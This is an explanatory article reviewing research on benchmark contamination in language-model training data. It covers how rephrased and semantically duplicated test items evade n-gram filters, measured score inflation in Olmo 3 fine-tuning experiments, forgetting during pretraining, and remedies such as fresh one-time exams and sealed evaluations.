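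The pipeline removed 20,671 training samples, about 0.09% of the total. These samples matched 1,808 of the benchmark questions (6.0%), across 22 of the 30 benchmarks. MMLU-Pro, a successor to MMLU, accounted for 1,254 of these questions. The pipeline also matched a quarter of MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH.

Some of the removed samples were MATH-500 problems in Chinese. A few of these asked for a quantity derived from the original answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. The pipeline also found a well-known puzzle about travelling a short distance, with 50 metres instead of 500. Some questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, matched training problems whose solutions contained the benchmark's answer as an intermediate step. An n-gram check would probably miss most of these matches.

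### Why many developers still use n-grams

Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* that n-gram matching dominates because it is simple and can handle large datasets. They describe embedding methods as too expensive at that scale.

Ai2's filter for Olmo 3, called decon, saves work by matching n-grams in two steps, since most documents need only the first. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), decon first checks n-grams at regular intervals in each document. If one matches a benchmark, decon counts how many neighbouring n-grams on both sides also match, and removes the document if the count is above a threshold.

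Ai2 applied the filter to midtraining and to the long-document training that followed, citing evidence that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. Midtraining comes between pretraining and post-training and uses a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. The midtraining mix contains 236 million documents, about ten times the number of samples that NVIDIA screened with its judge.

Other developers have since adopted decon. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a November report on a family of open models, describes a version that looks for eight-token matches, and acknowledges that this version will not find paraphrased or translated test items. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred model released the same month, describes a version adapted to ignore variant spellings of Arabic letters. This version also checks every three tokens instead of the default ten, because at the default setting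 decon could have missed 7.61% of the benchmark entries.

*MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a translated training set of more than a trillion tokens in 36 languages. Its developers filtered the source documents by matching 8- to 13-grams, but they acknowledge that translated test items can evade such checks and still raise scores.

The compute required is a good reason not to run an LLM judge on every document, but a weaker reason not to use embeddings. At the speed that Spiesberger and colleagues achieved, embedding all of Olmo 3's pretraining data would take at most about 38,000 GPU-hours. That is a lot for a university group but little compared with the compute needed to train a large model. A developer could also run a judge on the much smaller post-training data and keep n-gram matching for the rest.

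The main limitation of the LLM decontaminator and its descendants is that they need access to the training data. Yang and colleagues describe detecting contamination without that access as an open problem. When a company keeps its training data secret, outsiders can't run the tool on it and have to rely on the company's own checks.

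## Rephrased test questions in real training data

In the 2023 experiments, Yang and colleagues leaked the tests on purpose. They also ran the LLM decontaminator on eleven public training sets to see whether such leaks happen by accident, and it flagged matches in all eleven.

### The 2023 scan

The table counts the test questions that had a match in each training set.

| Training set | Texts searched | Benchmark | Questions matched | Share |
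|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack (4 GB sample) | 500,000 | HumanEval | 31 of 164 | 18.9% |
| StarCoder-Data (2.4 GB sample) | 500,000 | HumanEval | 26 of 164 | 15.9% |
| CodeExercise-Python | 27,000 | HumanEval | 26 of 164 | 15.9% |
| CodeAlpaca | 20,000 | HumanEval | 21 of 164 | 12.8% |
| RedPajama (16 GB sample) | 1,625,000 | HumanEval | 14 of 164 | 8.5% |
| Evol-Instruct-Code | 78,300 | HumanEval | 13 of 164 | 7.9% |
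| Rosetta Code | 4,260 | HumanEval | 4 of 164 | 2.4% |
| MATHInstruct | 262,000 | MATH | 769 of 5,000 | 15.4% |
| MATH's own training split | 7,500 | MATH | 79 of 5,000 | 1.58% |
| FLAN CoT | 184,000 | MMLU | 76 of 14,042 | 0.5% |
| WizardLM-Evol-Instruct | 143,000 | MMLU | 75 of 14,042 | 0.5% |

CodeAlpaca is the clearest case of an accidental leak. OpenAI's Davinci-003 wrote its 20,000 examples using self-instruct, a technique in which a model writes new tasks based on a few samples. One HumanEval problem is to write a function that adds up the numbers from 1 to n. CodeAlpaca contains the same task, with a different function name and a loop instead of Python's built-in sum.

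The writing model may have reworded a HumanEval problem it saw in training, or it may have written a typical beginner's exercise, as the benchmark's human writers had. The scan can't distinguish these explanations. In both cases, a developer who trains on CodeAlpaca never handles the benchmark itself and has no reason to suspect a leak.

### What the counts include

The figures for The Stack, StarCoder-Data and RedPajama come from small samples of much larger collections. The full collections probably contain matches for more of the 164 problems. The samples also differ in size, so the table is a poor guide to which collection is cleaner.

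Some of the matches are close to verbatim, although the paper labels them all "rephrased samples". Its MATHInstruct examples repeat MATH problems word for word and add a sentence such as "Let's write a Python program to solve it." The example from The Stack reproduces a HumanEval problem's whole description, including its six sample inputs, between labels for a prompt and a solution. Someone had probably uploaded benchmark material to GitHub. A check for 13-word overlaps would easily catch this example. Yang and colleagues don't report how many of their matches an n-gram check would also find, so the table doesn't measure how much the usual checks miss.

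Other matches are so ordinary that they may have arisen independently. In Evol-Instruct-Code, the example is a function for the nth Fibonacci number, a common exercise in programming courses. In FLAN CoT, it is a question about the meat in a Reuben sandwich, preceded by a passage that gives the answer. These texts do help a model with the test questions, but one would also expect to find them in any large collection of code or general knowledge.

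The MMLU figures are the least reliable. MMLU has so many questions that a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would produce about 70 false matches in a clean dataset, compared with less than one for HumanEval.

The 79 matches between MATH's training and test sets are a defect in the benchmark, since its developers supplied both sets. MATHInstruct draws on MATH, but those 79 matches can account for only about a tenth of its 769.

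### The search of Olmo 3

Spiesberger and colleagues searched a larger body of text for semantic duplicates, their broader class of matches. They chose Olmo 3 because its training data is public, and searched all of its post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data.

One of their examples comes from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks for beginners. The task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The matching problem in the fine-tuning data is to find the largest sum of any run of consecutive numbers in a list. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the same algorithm solves both. Yang and colleagues' definition would not cover this pair, because neither text is a rewording of the other.

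For each test item, a judge model checked up to 100 of the most similar texts in each of five training datasets. Every MBPP item had at least one duplicate, and for about 90% of them the most similar text was a duplicate. Of the 468 Codeforces problems, 75.9% had at least one duplicate, and for 28.4% the most similar text was a duplicate.

The broader definition accounts for much of the difference from 2023. Spiesberger and colleagues sorted the Codeforces pairs by type, and only 27% were near-verbatim copies, paraphrases or translations into another human or programming language. In 63%, the problems differed but had the same algorithm. For a sample of MBPP pairs, the corresponding figures were 30% and 43%.

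Spiesberger and colleagues call their prevalence figures lower bounds, because they searched so little of the pretraining data and because the judge missed some real duplicates in the accuracy test described earlier. However, false alarms would inflate the figures. The search produced up to 234,000 Codeforces pairs, and only 1,150 passed both the judge and a second check by a stronger model. Wrongly accepting just 0.5% of harmless pairs would produce about that many, and the paper reports no error rate for the two checks combined. The copies and paraphrases are probably real, but the 75.9% figure also depends on many harder judgements about shared algorithms. The MBPP result is more reliable, because with one comparison per item, a 0.5% false-alarm rate could not produce duplicates for 90% of items.

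They then ran the duplicates through published filters. The best single filter, GPT-4's 50-character rule, removed 6.5% of the Codeforces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. All the filters combined removed 10.9% and 0.6%, so a developer who relied on them would leave nearly all of these duplicates in place. Ai2 had already filtered parts of the data, which presumably removed many of the easy matches, and text-matching rules can't be expected to recognise a shared algorithm.

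The search also found that at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic-grid puzzles, was in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data word for word. Ai2 had reported a ZebraLogic score for the model and has since corrected the error.

### How much the duplicates raise scores

To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original questions from both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote worked solutions for the training items. The researchers used 250 murder mysteries from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Each is a long story with two suspects. MuSR's developers had generated each story from a tree of clues, so the researchers could make a duplicate by generating a new story from the same tree, or from a version of the tree changed in ways that didn't affect the answer.

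The table gives accuracy in percent on the half with duplicates in the training data and on the held-out half. Ranges cover several kinds of duplicate or several sources of text.

| Fine-tuning data | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 66.0 | 36.9 | 46.4 |
| exact copies | 87.9 / 87.3 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 |
| semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 / 86.0–87.9 | 28.0–39.2 / 28.4–36.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 |
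| similar texts, not duplicates (held-out only) | 65.3–68.6 | 22.9 | 48.8 |

On MuSR, the model's score rose as much on the held-out half as on the other half, which memorised answers can't explain. Spiesberger and colleagues call this "shallow generalization", meaning that the model gets better at the benchmark's kind of question but not at related tasks. Its score on True Detective, another set of mysteries, stayed at 28–30%.

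The other benchmarks don't fit this account as well. Semantic duplicates barely helped on ZebraLogic, and one type lowered the score by almost nine points. On MBPP they raised the held-out score by seven points, but they also raised the score on HumanEval, the control benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%. Because the improvement carried over to a different programming benchmark, it looks more like better programming ability than an inflated score.

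The MuSR result also lacks an important comparison, because Spiesberger and colleagues report no run trained on new mysteries that duplicate no test item. If such mysteries helped just as much, the cause of the gain would be practice with that type of puzzle. The researchers conclude that duplication causes the gain because training on merely similar texts did not produce it. But the searched data contained nothing much like a MuSR mystery, so those texts gave the model no practice with the format.

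In a second experiment, the researchers tried to use a realistic rate of duplicates, which they estimated from the MBPP search as 4 in every 10,000 training texts for any given test item. They applied that rate to MuSR by replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with duplicates, four for each of 125 mysteries. After ten passes, all three models had higher held-out scores than after the same training without duplicates: 62.4% against 51.0% for Olmo 3, 68.9% against 59.0% for Qwen3, and 74.7% against 63.3% for Qwen3.5.

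These gains of 10 to 11 points are the best available evidence that a modest share of duplicates can matter, but they are not an estimate of how inflated any published MuSR score is. This is because the rate comes from a benchmark of beginners' exercises, and the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR. Together the duplicates made up 5% of the training data. Part of Olmo 3's gap also arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse between the fifth and tenth passes. At the fifth pass, there was no gap on held-out items.

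Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge other limits. True Detective is a weak control because Olmo 3 scores near chance on it, and ARC-Challenge, the control for ZebraLogic, tests science rather than logic puzzles. The split-half experiments used LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights, and full fine-tuning might have different effects. Fine-tuning may also be a poor model of pretraining.

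### Forgetting

Pretraining does seem different. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch. They inserted exact copies of benchmark questions into the training data, repeated between 4 and 144 times, and compared accuracy on them with accuracy on 10,000 held-out questions.

The effect depended heavily on the amount of other training data. A common rule of thumb, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. A 774-million-parameter model trained on that amount scored 64.8% on questions it had seen four times and 49.2% on held-out ones. In another run, the researchers inserted the copies early in a smaller model's training and then continued with new text. After five times the Chinchilla amount of new text, even 144 copies gave no measurable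 advantage. Many recent models are trained on more than ten times the Chinchilla amount.

They also inserted four benchmarks, four times each, partway through the training of OLMo-7B, an earlier Ai2 model. Accuracy rose by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step by multiplying them by 1 − *γλ*, where *γ* is the learning rate and *λ* the decay setting. By step *t*, the direct contribution of an update made at step *s* has therefore been multiplied by the product of (1 − *γᵢλ*) over the steps *i* in between. Bordt and colleagues calculate that this product falls to about zero for the first 40% of OLMo-7B's training data and, on an assumed decay setting, for the first 10% of Llama 3 405B's. In their experiments,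 models forgot even faster than the product fell.

These results are compatible with the Olmo 3 study because the leaks were timed differently. Bordt and colleagues put the leak in pretraining, then trained on a great deal of new text. Spiesberger and colleagues put it in the final fine-tuning data and trained on the same examples ten times before testing. When Bordt and colleagues repeated a fixed set of text after the leak, forgetting stopped before the advantage was gone. The effect of a leak early in pretraining is therefore likely to fade, while the effect of one in the fine-tuning data may well last until the test, and Olmo 3 had duplicates in both.

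The forgetting result is less reassuring for two other reasons. Bordt and colleagues kept the number of copies fixed while they added clean data, but semantic duplicates occur naturally throughout a corpus, so a larger corpus will usually contain more of them. Also, the baseline in their from-scratch experiments was the score on held-out questions from the same benchmarks. If the leak had raised scores on those questions too, as it did on MuSR, the measured gain would have been smaller than the real one.

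### Fresh one-time exams

Yang and colleagues also proposed testing models on new questions, such as those from weekly Codeforces contests, and using each set only once. This second remedy doesn't need access to training data. Many old Codeforces problems now have duplicates in Olmo 3's data, which supports using each set only once. But if most duplicates are different problems solved by the same algorithm, a new contest problem may already have some on the day it appears.

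LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that Stoica co-authored in 2024, applied the idea by collecting contest problems with their release dates, so that testers can choose problems newer than a model's training data. Such benchmarks become outdated quickly unless someone keeps adding new problems. *USA* (2026), a September paper on training language agents, uses a version of LiveCodeBench whose newest problems date from April 2025. LiveBench, which covers mathematics, coding, reasoning and other skills, replaces about a sixth of its questions each month, according to *Position* (2026).

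Testing on new questions can change a study's conclusions. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compared techniques for improving the quality of machine-written code. On an extended version of HumanEval, almost every technique made the two strongest models less accurate, by up to 9.94 points. On contests held after the models' training cutoffs, no technique made a clear difference. Kadam attributes much of the apparent harm to the older benchmark, which is probably contaminated and on which scores are already close to the maximum.

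However, a recent date does not guarantee a clean test. *ScienceArena* (2026) tested models on science olympiads and identified only one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose release clearly preceded the exams. It did not treat even those dates as proof that the test was clean. A steady score across a model's cutoff date is not good evidence that the model is clean, either. *Test of Time* (2025) used a model to rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems without changing their solutions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on original problems from after their cutoffs than on earlier ones, but this drop was no longer clear on the rewritten problems.

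Expert-written questions are also expensive. Sun and colleagues note that GPQA's 448 questions cost more than $120,000, which makes it tempting to have a model update an old benchmark instead. They scored such updates on two measures. Fidelity is the share of questions on which a clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the update. Resistance is the share of updated questions on which a clean model and a contaminated one get the same result.

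Rewording questions did not reliably improve resistance, but having a model write new questions based on the old ones did so on both benchmarks where it was tried. On MMLU, the best of these methods raised resistance from 0.85 to 0.97 under heavy contamination, but its fidelity was only 0.66, so the new test measured something rather different. Heavy rewriting can also make the recorded answer wrong, as happened when "At what age can you vote?" became a question about the United States.

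LMSYS's own Chatbot Arena avoids fixed questions by having users write new ones every day. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could still gain an unfair advantage, because the Arena let them test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. A company that can do this benefits even from chance variation. When the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

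Companies also received users' questions from these tests, and the largest companies received far more than others. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test set built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The change did little for other tasks. The experiment used no copies of the test questions, so new questions alone don't prevent a developer from training for the kind of question a test contains. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, and they disclose this interest.

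*LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes a stricter exam, in which developers would submit their final models while the questions were still sealed. The organisers would run every model the same way and publish the questions afterwards.
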